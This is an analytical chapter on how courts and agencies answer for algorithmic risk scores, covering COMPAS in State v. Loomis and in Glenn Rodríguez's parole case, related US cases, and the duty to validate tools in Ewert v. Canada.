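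This is a good reply about wrong inputs but a poor one about a faulty model. A defendant can confirm that the police have arrested him twelve times without learning whether the model gives those arrests the right weight. To judge the model, the justices had to look at studies that compared scores with later reoffending, and these disagreed. New York officials had found the general scale's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. The state's final report in 2010 called COMPAS reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. An analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that the tool was far more likely to misclassify Black defendants than white defendants as higher risk, which Northpointe disputed. Wisconsin had not completed its own study. The justices chose to require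 warnings about these problems instead of excluding the scores.

Loomis next argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS compares people with groups. According to Northpointe's own guide, the tool could identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". The corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, who would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that a sentence resting mainly on such a score would raise a due-process problem. But they thought a score could help a judge who considered it with other evidence, and they expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the person. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases.

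Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took gender into account. Because of the secrecy, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis said that the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The justices held that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. On the second point, they considered Horne's reasons rather than how the score was calculated. But if being male raised the score and the score influenced Horne, gender could have contributed to the sentence without being one of his reasons.

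### What judges may do with a score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS as one factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, in assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and in setting the terms of probation and supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe.

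The justices explained that sentences also serve to punish and to deter, and that a forecast of reoffending has little bearing on what a person deserves for a past crime. This is a sensible reason to keep scores from influencing the length of a sentence, but it is harder to keep them from influencing the choice of prison. A judge who decides that an offender cannot live safely in the community will usually choose prison, so a score that is allowed to inform the first decision will also inform the second. The rule against using scores to "determine" whether someone goes to prison therefore works only if the word means "settle on its own", and the warning in Loomis's report could easily mean something stricter.

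Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and, in addition, tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
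- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices expected the list to change as new research appeared. If a Wisconsin study were completed, for example, someone would have to remove or rewrite the caution about validation.

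Some of these cautions are much easier to act on than others. A judge who reads that COMPAS was not built for sentencing can decide not to use it to set the length of a sentence. But if she reads that the scores may be too high for minority defendants, she does not learn by how much, so she cannot correct for it. She might ignore the caution or lower the score by a guess, but neither would make the score more accurate.

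Judges must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". This duty matters most for answerability, because it prevents a judge from giving the score as her whole explanation. But the score can still affect the sentence, because sentencing law usually leaves the judge a choice. If the same facts could support either two years in prison or a long probation, the score could lead her to choose prison, even though she could defend that sentence without mentioning it.

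### Would the sentence have been the same?

At a later hearing, Horne said that if the report had not mentioned COMPAS, the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He had used the scores to corroborate the other evidence. The justices accepted this and found that he had given the scores "little or no weight".

If Horne was right, the scores were not a cause of the sentence under the "but for" test, but they may have been one under the NESS test. The seriousness of the crime and the high scores might together have been enough for Horne to refuse probation, even if Loomis had done well on supervision in the past.

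Both tests would exclude the scores if Horne had firmly made up his mind before he turned to them. His later account suggests something like this, since he said he identified the relevant factors in Loomis's history and offences and only "then" went to COMPAS for support. At the sentencing, however, he named the risk tools alongside Loomis's history as evidence of an extremely high risk, and did not suggest that he had considered them last.

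The only direct evidence about Horne's thinking came from Horne, after Loomis had challenged the sentence. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter on human oversight of algorithms, cites research on cognitive biases and concludes that people are extremely poor at recognising when irrelevant factors have influenced them. Horne may therefore have been sincere but mistaken about what influenced him. Wisconsin law also requires the defendant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, which is difficult when the main evidence of the judge's reasoning is his own account.

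Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Judge Horne had never referred to COMPAS, but argued that considering the scores was an error whatever else supported the sentence. On this view, a defendant has a right to a fair procedure without having to show that a fairer one would have produced a shorter sentence. The justices did not need to decide whether this view was correct, because they held that considering the scores was permissible.

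None of this affects Horne's role-responsibility. He alone had the power to sentence Loomis, regardless of how much the scores influenced him. He also had to give reasons, because Wisconsin's appeal courts can overturn a sentence that lacks "an explained judicial reasoning process". Loomis wanted a new hearing, not a sanction against Horne, whom judicial immunity would have protected. On Gardner's view, Horne has to include the scores in his answer if they were among his reasons in 2013, even if he did not need them.

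It is less clear whether Horne was to blame for anything. The justices counted it in his favour that he had read the warning in the presentence report, because it meant he knew the limits on using the scores. But it could also count against him, since a judge who reads that scores are not for deciding on prison and then cites them when refusing probation has less excuse than one who never saw the warning. He could not have known the fuller list of cautions, which the justices wrote three years later. If he gave the scores almost no weight, his mistake was at most a careless choice of words.

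### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the Wisconsin Supreme Court's result but worried about the majority's use of "consider" and "rely" as if they were interchangeable. Her concurrence used dictionary definitions, under which relying on something means depending on it or placing full confidence in it, while considering it means observing, contemplating or weighing it. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS along with other factors, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

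The lawyers had not distinguished the words either. The state's brief had a heading about "the circuit court's reliance on the COMPAS report". In *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), treated this as a change of position, because the state had argued before Horne that he did not rely on the report.

Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it is clear in extreme cases. A judge who sends everyone with a score above seven to prison is relying on the tool, while one who glances at a score and sets it aside is not. The distinction is less clear when a judge weighs a score against other evidence and it changes her sentence. She has considered the score, but her sentence also depended on it. If that counts as forbidden reliance, a judge may weigh a score only when the result would be the same without it, and there is little point in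 weighing it. If it is permissible, "rely" must mean something stronger, such as trusting the score without question. The second reading fits the majority's opinion better, since that opinion allows scores to inform decisions about supervision.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson was more concerned about whether judges could weigh a score intelligently. She would have required them to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. She accepted that trial judges were busy and had few resources, but pointed out that they already had a duty to explain their sentences. A fuller record would also give appeal courts something to review.

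Abrahamson also criticized her colleagues for refusing, without explanation, Northpointe's offer to file a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy. At the hearing, they had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. She thought the refusal was a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get" and was citing Northpointe's publications anyway. The company had an obvious financial interest, but the justices could have allowed for that when they read the brief. It might have told them much about the evidence for COMPAS without revealing the weights.

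### Answering for a score with secret workings

In a related drug case, Horne had counted a death that followed Loomis's supply of pills as an aggravating factor. Both sides later agreed that Loomis's actions had no connection to the death, and Horne reduced that sentence to three years. This mistake could be corrected because someone could investigate the claim and show that it was false. If COMPAS had given too much weight to some item in Loomis's record, neither side could have found the mistake in the same way, because the tool's weighting was secret.

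The officials who filled in the assessments could not have explained the scores either. According to a corrections department manual that Rosenberg quotes, assessors' training did not cover how the questions were weighted or how an answer affected the result. Assessors were to consult a supervisor if a court wanted testimony about the weights or the science behind the tool. Rosenberg accepted that COMPAS was presumably "math" and not "magic", but a defendant had no means of challenging its conclusions.

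Secrecy also made it hard for Horne to know what the scores added. He said they reinforced his other findings, which included Loomis's criminal history. But according to the defence expert, David Thompson, the risk scores were based only on criminal history, current age and age at first offence. The scores could not corroborate that history merely by repeating it, though they could still add something, because the model may combine the facts of a record more accurately than a judge would. To give a score the right weight, a judge would still need some idea of how much of the information behind it she had already counted.

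One reply is that judges answer for the sentence, not the score. A judge who accepts a doctor's diagnosis has to explain why she trusted the doctor and how the diagnosis affected the sentence, but not the biochemistry. Likewise, Horne could explain why he refused probation without knowing any of the model's weights. This reply fits Cane's emphasis on authority, and under it, a judge cannot use the developer's secrecy to excuse her own decision.

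We think the reply is right about who must answer, but a judge who gives a score weight should also be able to say why it deserves that weight. She could point to a good local validation study and to evidence that the tool suits the decision she is making. Horne had neither, because Wisconsin had not validated the tool and Northpointe had not designed it for sentencing. Without such evidence, a judge can still answer well for the sentence by giving the score very little weight and relying on reasons she understands. The justices found that Horne did this, but if so, the scores seem to have served little purpose.

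*Supervising Automated Decisions* goes further and argues that no amount of human discretion can make up for an unsuitable tool. It says judges should not override a tool that predicts better than people do, and should not use one that predicts worse. It calls Wisconsin's approach, in which judges correct for a doubtful tool case by case, an unhappy compromise. This is a strong argument against relying on vague warnings, but it is too sweeping. A tool that is better on average can still miss an unusual fact, such as a recent injury that leaves a violent offender unable to walk, and a judge who knows about it has good reason to depart from the score.

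The chapter also argues that a forecast of someone's conduct needs more justification than evidence such as a DNA match. Courts can trust DNA-matching software if tests show it is accurate, even if the company keeps the code secret. But a court that imprisons people partly on a forecast should use only facts about their own past choices, made when they could have known the consequences. Otherwise they had no fair chance to avoid the punishment. To apply this test, a court must know which facts produced the forecast.

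Such a test does not necessarily require a company to publish its code. Someone with access to the software could alter one answer at a time, such as entering six arrests for Loomis instead of twelve, and see how the score changes. This would not reveal the whole model, but he and the judge would learn which parts of his record affected the score most.

### Malenchik v. State

Six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar result with much more enthusiasm for the tools. Malenchik, who was 20, had admitted receiving stolen property and being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on a tool called the LSI-R, which put him in its high-risk category. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

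The justices held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and should not determine the total length of a sentence. It can, however, inform how the offender serves the sentence, including whether the judge suspends part of it. The LSI-R's manual stated that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". Within these limits, the justices encouraged judges to use such scores wherever possible. They accepted that a score might repeat other evidence, since presentence reports often contain repetition.

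The distinction between the length of a sentence and the manner of serving it was hard to apply even to Malenchik's hearing. The transcript had so little punctuation that the justices could not tell whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending high "according to the LSIR" or had meant that the scores indicated what treatment Malenchik needed. They upheld the sentence because his criminal record, his offending on probation and his dishonesty supported it on their own.

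The rule applies to low scores as well. In *J.S. v. State* (2010), a companion case summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial court should have counted his relatively low LSI-R score in his favour. Under *Malenchik*, a score is neither a mitigating nor an aggravating circumstance, although a defendant can still use a low one to argue for a suspended sentence. The Wisconsin court quoted *Malenchik* with approval but added the written cautions, which Indiana had not required.

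### How later courts have used the ruling

The US Supreme Court declined to review *Loomis* in 2017, which left other states free to set their own rules. Those states have mostly dealt with narrower questions than whether a score is fair.

In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated a sentence because the defence had not seen enough of the risk assessment. John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and his LSI-R assessment rated him high risk. His lawyer asked for the questions, the answers and the number of points for each, but received only a cover page. The court held that this violated both a Kansas statute and due process. Its order excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested, so the decision did not reveal the developer's method.

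The score also mattered more in Walls's case than in Loomis's. Kansas law allowed the court to place Walls under the stricter form of probation supervision only if the tool rated his risk as moderate or higher, so no judge could have said that the result would have been the same without the score. This makes the argument for disclosure especially strong, although the opinion is unpublished and so has limited value as precedent.

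Iowa's courts took longer to reach the issue. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) explains that the state's highest court decided three cases at once and avoided the constitutional question in all of them, because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. In one of the cases, *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), prosecutors had agreed to recommend a suspended sentence for Guise's burglary. The trial judge rejected the agreement, citing Guise's risk level, and sent him to prison for up to ten years. Yet the tool had recommended only that officials supervise him "at an intensive level", and the presentence report contained a single sentence about the tool.

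Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late, but he called the due-process argument "certainly not frivolous". He compared risk scores with the FBI's bullet-matching evidence, which experts had presented for years without explaining how little a match meant. He wrote that a court should not accept a conclusion without its statistical context. He also thought that by 2017 a competent defence lawyer should have known the main criticisms of risk tools. Defence lawyers therefore have a role too, because if they do not challenge a score at sentencing, an appeal court may never ask the judge to justify using it.

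The following year, in *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court again found that the defendant had raised his due-process claim too late. But it held that a judge does not abuse her discretion by considering risk tools as they appear in the presentence report, and the Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) then applied that ruling to a defendant named Thurman. That ruling is more permissive than *Loomis*, since a judge can take the results at face value without a list of cautions.

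In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals heard the opposite complaint. Sheets argued that the trial judge had failed to recognise that he was allowed to consider the risk information in the presentence report. The court upheld the convictions but vacated the sentences and ordered a new sentencing hearing. A judge may decide that a score deserves no weight, but she is not exercising her discretion if she ignores it because she believes the law forbids her to consider it.

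## A disputed input: Glenn Rodríguez's parole score

Eric Loomis accepted that the information on his COMPAS form was accurate, but Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, believed that one answer on his form was wrong and was helping to keep him in prison. A court had sentenced Rodríguez decades earlier, and a parole board had to decide whether to release him under supervision. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in "Code of Silence" (*Washington Monthly*, 2017), relying largely on his letter to her and on what he told her afterwards.

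### Question 19

Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he was in Eastern Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison he had asked to move to for its college courses. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans for four and a half years and volunteered with a youth programme for eleven. He had no disciplinary infractions in the previous decade, and he had a job and a place to live waiting for him.

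In July 2016, the parole board refused to release Rodríguez. The commissioners found his release "not compatible with the welfare of society" and listed his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" as a significant concern.

New York's version of COMPAS has two inputs about misconduct. One is the prisoner's official disciplinary record, and the other is the assessor's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" In New York prisons, the assessor is an offender rehabilitation coordinator, and Rodríguez's coordinator had ticked "yes".

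The answer to Question 19 is an opinion. The question does not define "notable" or specify a period, so a coordinator thinking about all twenty-six years might answer differently from one thinking about the last ten. Rodríguez noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their assessors had ticked "no".

Rodríguez learned how much question 19 mattered by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his own except on that question. When another man was reassessed, only his answer to that question changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

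Rodríguez complained in writing to a supervisor at Eastern. In September 2016, the rehabilitation coordinator wrote to him that the answer "should be changed" and that "we need to make sure the original one isn't used" at his next hearing. This letter is the best evidence that the answer was wrong, since it came from the prison's own staff. Its writer may not have been the coordinator who ticked the box, because Wexler calls the writer "she" and the coordinator who ticked the box "he".

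No new assessment followed. Rodríguez wrote to several lawyers and filed a formal complaint with the prison's Inmate Grievance Resolution Committee, but nobody corrected the score. In January 2017, he went before the board again with the same form and told the commissioners that the score did not represent who he was. One of them said that he was still young enough to rebuild his life and that they would like to give him that opportunity. The board granted him parole, and he left prison in mid-May, according to Wexler's shorter article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017).

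The two articles differ slightly. In The New York Times, Wexler writes that Rodríguez could not persuade anyone to correct the error. He had persuaded a coordinator that the answer was wrong, but this did not lead to a correction. She also presents the score as the reason for the first refusal, although in the passage she quotes, the board treats it as one significant concern.

### How much the answer mattered

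The score that fell from 8 to 1 was another man's, and the same answer can matter more for some people than for others, even in a very simple model. Suppose a tool adds up points, a "yes" adds four, and a total of six or more counts as high. A man with seven points from his other answers is rated high whatever the assessor ticks, and a man with one point is not rated high either way. A man with three points is rated high only if the assessor ticks "yes".

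Rodríguez's comparison with the man whose other answers matched his own is therefore more relevant, although Washington Monthly does not give that man's score. Together, the comparisons make it likely, but don't prove, that question 19 was largely responsible for Rodríguez's high score. He could not calculate the effect himself because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, kept the weights secret.

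The corrections department, however, could have tested the effect of the error without the weights by entering "no" and comparing the two scores, as someone evidently did for the other prisoner. Secrecy mattered because it made the request easier to ignore. As Wexler points out, without the weights nobody can usually tell whether a mistake affected the score, so staff may think it isn't worth the time to correct. A prisoner then has to show that the error matters before anyone will run the test that could show it.

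How much the score affected the board is also uncertain. The board granted Rodríguez parole at the second hearing despite a high score, so a high score did not by itself rule out release. But this doesn't show that the July panel would have refused him without the score. The score may have been a cause of that refusal on the "but for" test. If his crime would have led the panel to refuse him anyway, the score could be a cause only on the NESS test. If the panel would have released him but for the disputed answer, that answer kept him in prison for about six more months, the time between the two hearings.

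The commissioners had to give reasons for refusing parole, but according to Wexler, they did not know how COMPAS calculated the score. They could explain why a high misconduct score worried them, but not how much it depended on a coordinator's opinion. They could still have asked why a man with no infractions for ten years had such a score. A forecast of misconduct in prison is weak evidence against a long record of good behaviour there, unless the commissioners have reason to distrust the record.

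### The duty to correct the form

The work of producing, correcting and using the score fell to different people:

| Who | Contribution | Power to put it right | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator | Ticked "yes" on question 19 | Could support a change to the answer | Why "yes" seemed correct |
| The corrections department | Supplied the score and ran the complaints procedure | Could reassess him and replace the score | What was on the form, and how the score changed after a reassessment |
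| Northpointe | Designed the scale and kept the weights secret | Could disclose the weights, but had no say over his record | How much a "yes" counted |
| The parole board | Refused release in July 2016 | Could give the score little or no weight | Why it refused release, but not how the answer affected the score |

The original tick may have been an honest mistake. The failure to act on the September letter is harder to excuse, because by then a member of staff had agreed that the answer should change and the hearing was still about four months away. The coordinator wrote that "we" needed to keep the old assessment from being used, without saying who would do it. This looks like a gap in role-responsibility, since nobody seems to have had the job of seeing the correction through. That makes it hard to blame any one official, but the department as a whole still failed to do something it could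 easily have done.

The board was poorly placed to catch such errors. *New York State Parole Board* (2017), a report by advocates, states that 12,000 prisoners appeared before the board each year. Commissioners could reasonably expect the prison to send them accurate forms, but they should be willing to listen when a prisoner says his form is wrong.

Long before COMPAS, a New York appeal court ordered officials in *Udzinski v. Coughlin* (1992) to correct a prisoner's records so that they no longer suggested he had sexually abused his victim with a knife. In *Matter of Staropoli v Botsford* (2020), the Appellate Division, Third Department, applied similar reasoning to a COMPAS form. Mark Staropoli's form described his crime as a "sex offense with force", although none of his convictions required proof of force. The corrections department rejected his grievance and his internal appeals, and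 a trial judge dismissed his lawsuit. The appeal judges revived the part about this description because it could mislead officials and prejudice later decisions about him. They sent the case back for the department to respond, without finally deciding whether it had to change the form.

Staropoli did not have to show how many points the description had added to his score. The rule is sensible because a prisoner cannot know the number while the weights are secret. Rodríguez might still have had a harder case, because a court can compare "force" with the legal definition of a crime but has no comparable definition of "notable disciplinary issues". The coordinator's letter would have helped him a great deal.

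Correcting the form also does not by itself change a decision the board has already made. In *Matter of Malerba v Evans* (2013), a prisoner won a new parole hearing because the board had not used COMPAS. It would be odd if a missing assessment justified a new hearing but a seriously wrong one never did. A useful duty to correct would require a named official to reassess the prisoner by a fixed date, send the new score to the board, and tell the board if it had already relied on the old one. The board could then decide whether the change was large enough to justify another hearing.

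The duty to give reasons has a similar weakness. At the 2015 oral argument in *Matter of Linares*, before the New York Court of Appeals, a prisoner's lawyer complained that commissioners could use COMPAS "in any manner they wish". New parole regulations took effect in September 2017, after both of Rodríguez's hearings. By 2021, the regulations required the board to consider the scores and, if it departed from them in refusing release, to name the scale and give an individual reason. This protects a prisoner whom the board refuses despite a low score, but it would not have helped Rodríguez, because a refusal that follows a high score is not a departure, even if the score is wrong.

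### Flores v. Stanford

Other New York prisoners have used a federal lawsuit to try to find out how COMPAS works. In March 2018, people serving sentences of up to life for crimes committed before they turned eighteen sued the parole commissioners. Their lawyers argued that parole hearings were their clients' only way out, according to *Juvenile Offenders in New York Find Parole a Distant Hope* (The Village Voice, 2018). The prisoners claimed that the board kept denying them parole without properly considering how young they were at the time of the crime or how much they had matured since.

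According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, a judge let the plaintiffs' main constitutional claims go ahead in 2019. They could ask the court to declare that the board was violating their rights, but the judge dismissed their requests for an order making the board change its practices.

Part of their complaint was that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them. L'Mani Delima, who was convicted at thirteen, had a high score for felony violence at twenty-six and had been refused parole three times. Northpointe's earlier disclosures confirmed that age affected the scores but not by how much. In February 2021, the court ordered the company to hand over the data it used to set the scales, along with its statistical models for general and violent reoffending. The order did not cover the prison-misconduct scale that Rodríguez had complained about.

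Northpointe then tried to stop the prisoners' expert, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, from seeing the material. She had publicly criticised COMPAS, tried to work out its formula, and said Northpointe should be put out of business. The company argued that giving her access would threaten its existence. It also pointed out that Delima was the only one of the eight named prisoners who had an unfavourable score on the scales in question when the board refused him parole.

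In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected both arguments. It found Rudin's comments troubling, but she did not work for a competitor, she had sworn to keep the material confidential, and the lawyers could not understand it without her. The judge also thought the treatment of age was relevant to the constitutional claims even if most of the prisoners had good scores. That seems a good reason for disclosure, although it would be hard to show that a favourable score caused the board to refuse someone parole.

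Wexler had recommended this kind of arrangement four years earlier. She argued that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing a company's methods, not to keep evidence from prisoners, and that courts can protect companies by restricting who sees the material. She noted that the developer of STRmix, a DNA-analysis program, already let defendants inspect its code on those terms and still had a successful business.

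But the restrictions also limited what the prisoners could learn. Only eight named lawyers and approved experts could see the material. The lawyers could not discuss it with their clients or use it outside the lawsuit, so no prisoner could cite it at his next parole hearing. The ruling allowed an expert to test the model and a court to hear the results, but it did not give Delima an explanation of his own score. In May 2023, in an op-ed announced by Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023), the law professor Martha Rayner was still complaining about the secrecy of COMPAS in New York parole decisions.

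The court has not decided whether the board's use of COMPAS is constitutional, as far as the public case summary shows. In February 2023, the judge told both sides to discuss a settlement and declined for the time being to let the prisoners sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The two sides were in mediation that May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026, but its summary records no developments after the mediation.

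### What carries over to sentencing

A defendant awaiting sentence can usually correct a wrong answer more easily than Rodríguez could. He has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and his lawyer can challenge the form before the judge decides. If the judge asks the agency to enter the corrected answer, everyone can see the new score without the developer revealing its secrets. But the lawyer still has to notice the mistake, and a vague question such as question 19 would be just as hard to dispute in court as in prison.

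Mistakes at sentencing may also be harder to undo. Rodríguez had another hearing six months later, whereas a defendant generally needs an appeal or a motion to reopen a sentence. New York's parole rules also require commissioners to consider COMPAS scores, while a Wisconsin judge is free to give them no weight. So a ruling about the parole board would not settle what a sentencing judge must do.

Some errors can pass from one setting to the other. In *Staropoli*, the appeal judges held that the corrections department was bound by the offence dates on the court's commitment form. If a court clerk enters a wrong date, prison staff may have to copy it even after the prisoner points out the mistake, and only the court that issued the form may be able to correct it.

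## The agency's duty to check its tools: Ewert v. Canada

Filling in a tool's form correctly does not help a prisoner if the tool works badly for people like him, and only someone with the records of many prisoners can check how well it works. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal prison service had breached a legal duty by using five tools on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the tools worked for them.

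### Jeffrey Ewert's scores

Jeffrey Ewert identifies as Métis, one of Canada's three recognised Indigenous peoples. He was serving two life sentences for strangling and sexually assaulting two women, one of whom died, in 1984. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, had assessed him with psychological tools and with actuarial tools, which estimate risk by applying fixed rules drawn from statistics on earlier offenders. Developers had built and tested the five tools he challenged mainly on non-Indigenous people.

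The PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, had the most influence on Ewert's case. Psychologists designed it to detect a personality disorder, but they also use it to predict reoffending. It has 20 items, each worth up to two points, and most of them belong to one of two groups. Factor 1 covers personality traits such as superficial charm, and Factor 2 covers past behaviour such as juvenile delinquency. In two assessments, Ewert scored in the 100th and 98th percentiles on Factor 1 but only the 51st and 61st on Factor 2.

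At trial, Justice Phelan of the Federal Court (2015) heard about a small study of Indigenous prisoners in which Factor 1 did not predict reoffending. The service's combined score for the two factors put Ewert above the cut-off for psychopathy, although he was about average on the factor that did predict reoffending. The problem also affected the VRAG and the SORAG, which estimate the chance of violent reoffending and give the PCL-R score more weight than any other item. A report that cited all three tools might seem to contain three separate warnings when much of the evidence was the same. The remaining tools were the Static-99, which uses unchanging facts about sex offenders, and the VRS-SO, which staff use to measure progress after treatment.

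Phelan found that the scores had affected Ewert's life in prison. Another patient on a treatment programme falsely accused him of inappropriate behaviour, and staff disbelieved Ewert because of his PCL-R score. A psychologist on that programme, who used the VRS-SO instead, put his risk at low to moderate. Two years later, another psychologist used the old PCL-R scores and rated him moderate to high. The score, which Phelan compared to "a branding", had contributed to his security classification and to refusals of escorted trips outside the prison. Ewert had waived every parole hearing, partly because he expected the scores to count against him.

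Ewert's own conduct had also contributed to some of these decisions, and Phelan did not require the tools to be the dominant cause. But nobody had established what score an unbiased tool would have given Ewert.

### Why test results count as information

Canada's Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". Government lawyers argued that this was a rule about record-keeping, so staff had to record Ewert's scores correctly but did not have to check whether the scores were valid.

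Justice Richard Wagner, writing for seven of the nine judges, rejected this. He reasoned that Parliament had written "any information", which in ordinary language includes a finding that a man is likely to be violent again. Parliament had listed specific kinds of information in neighbouring sections when it wanted to cover only those. The government's lawyers had also defended actuarial tools as more objective than a clinician's opinion. Wagner replied that if the tools were valuable because scientists could validate them, that was "all the more reason" to expect the service to make sure they were accurate.

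The lawyers also objected that a forecast can be strong or weak but never "accurate". Wagner thought the duty still made sense, because the service could take steps to rely on scores that predict strongly rather than poorly. He added that a culturally biased tool might underestimate risk as well as overestimate it, and that underestimates would endanger the public.

Justice Malcolm Rowe, joined by Justice Suzanne Côté, agreed with the government about the statute. The next subsection lets prisoners ask for corrections to "information", meaning facts such as a criminal record, and Rowe found it implausible that Parliament had changed the word's meaning between the two subsections. In his view, the service would breach its duty if it carelessly recorded a score in the 98th percentile as the 89th, but not if it used an untested tool. He thought a prisoner who objected to the tool itself should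 ask a court to review a decision based on it.

Rowe also questioned the limits of the duty, asking whether the service would have to test each tool separately for Métis prisoners, people who live on reserves and women, and how well a tool must predict to count as accurate. These are fair questions, and the majority did not answer them. They matter less in this case because Ewert was not asking for a finer breakdown, and the service had done no research of its own on whether the five tools worked for Indigenous prisoners as a whole.

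### Who had to prove what

The Federal Court of Appeal (2016) had dismissed Ewert's case because he could not prove that the tools produced false results, or were likely to. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart (not H. L. A. Hart), thought some cultural bias was more likely than not, but could not say whether it was small enough to tolerate.

The Supreme Court of Canada asked instead whether the service had taken all reasonable steps. Ewert still had to prove that it had not, but he did not have to prove that the tools were wrong. In practice, he had to show that the service had failed to address a reason to doubt the tools. There was plenty of evidence that it had. The service had known of the concern since 2000, and had stopped using a different tool on Indigenous prisoners because of it. Researchers in Britain, the United States and Australia had tested tools on cultural minorities.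 Larry Motiuk, a former head of the service's own research branch, agreed that studies of the five tools were feasible, though difficult.

Under the appeal court's approach, a prisoner could enforce the duty to investigate only by completing the investigation himself. The service would have been safer from a lawsuit the longer it went without doing research. Stephen Hart described three ways to look for bias. Researchers can examine whether, across different populations, a test's items group together in the same way, each item measures the same thing, and scores have the same relationship to reoffending. Phelan thought it hardly practical for an individual to attempt these checks.

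To illustrate the last of these, suppose that the reoffending rate in one group is 20 per cent plus 3 percentage points for every point of the score, and in another it is 5 per cent plus the same 3 percentage points per point. A score of 10 then goes with a rate of 50 per cent in the first group and 35 per cent in the second. Plotted against the score, the two rates form lines with the same slope but different intercepts. Higher scores mean higher risk in both groups, but anyone who applies the first group's rates to everyone will overestimate the second group's risk by 15 percentage points. The slopes can also differ. If the second group's rate rose by only half a percentage point for each point of the score, the score would be of little use for distinguishing its higher-risk members from its lower-risk ones.

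Such research has since gone ahead outside the federal service. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026), which cites *Ewert*, examines the individual items and predictions of two tools used on Indigenous and non-Indigenous men in Quebec.

Motiuk had suggested at trial that the psychologists the service retained were responsible for the tools. Phelan replied that the legislation did not allow the service to shift its responsibility to them. A psychologist who gives a test has duties of her own, such as scoring it properly, but she may have neither the records nor the budget for a national study. Phelan's ruling fits the condition that a duty be assigned only to a person or body able to carry it out.

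### The Charter claims and the declaration

All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. Section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids the state to deprive people of liberty arbitrarily, which here means without any rational connection to the state's purpose. A badly flawed tool may still predict something, and Ewert had not shown that these tools predicted nothing about Indigenous prisoners. He also asked the judges to recognise a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, but he didn't argue for it in detail. His equality claim under section 15 failed because he had shown only a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, without showing that they overestimated anyone's risk or led to harsher treatment.

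Doubts about the tools therefore helped Ewert prove a breach of the statute, because it regulated the effort the service had to make. The same uncertainty defeated his Charter claims, which depended on what the tools did, because the evidence he needed did not exist.

| Court | Duty to keep information accurate | Charter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court (2015) | Breached | Breach of section 7; too little evidence under section 15 | Interim ban on using the results for Ewert, with a study and a wider ban to follow |
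| Federal Court of Appeal (2016) | No breach proved | No breach proved | Case dismissed |
| Supreme Court of Canada (2018) | Breached, by seven votes to two | No breach, unanimously | A declaration |

The judges issued a declaration, a formal ruling on the legal position, that the service had breached its duty. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge each one separately. The judges did not restore Phelan's ban, and Ewert had given up his claim for damages at trial.

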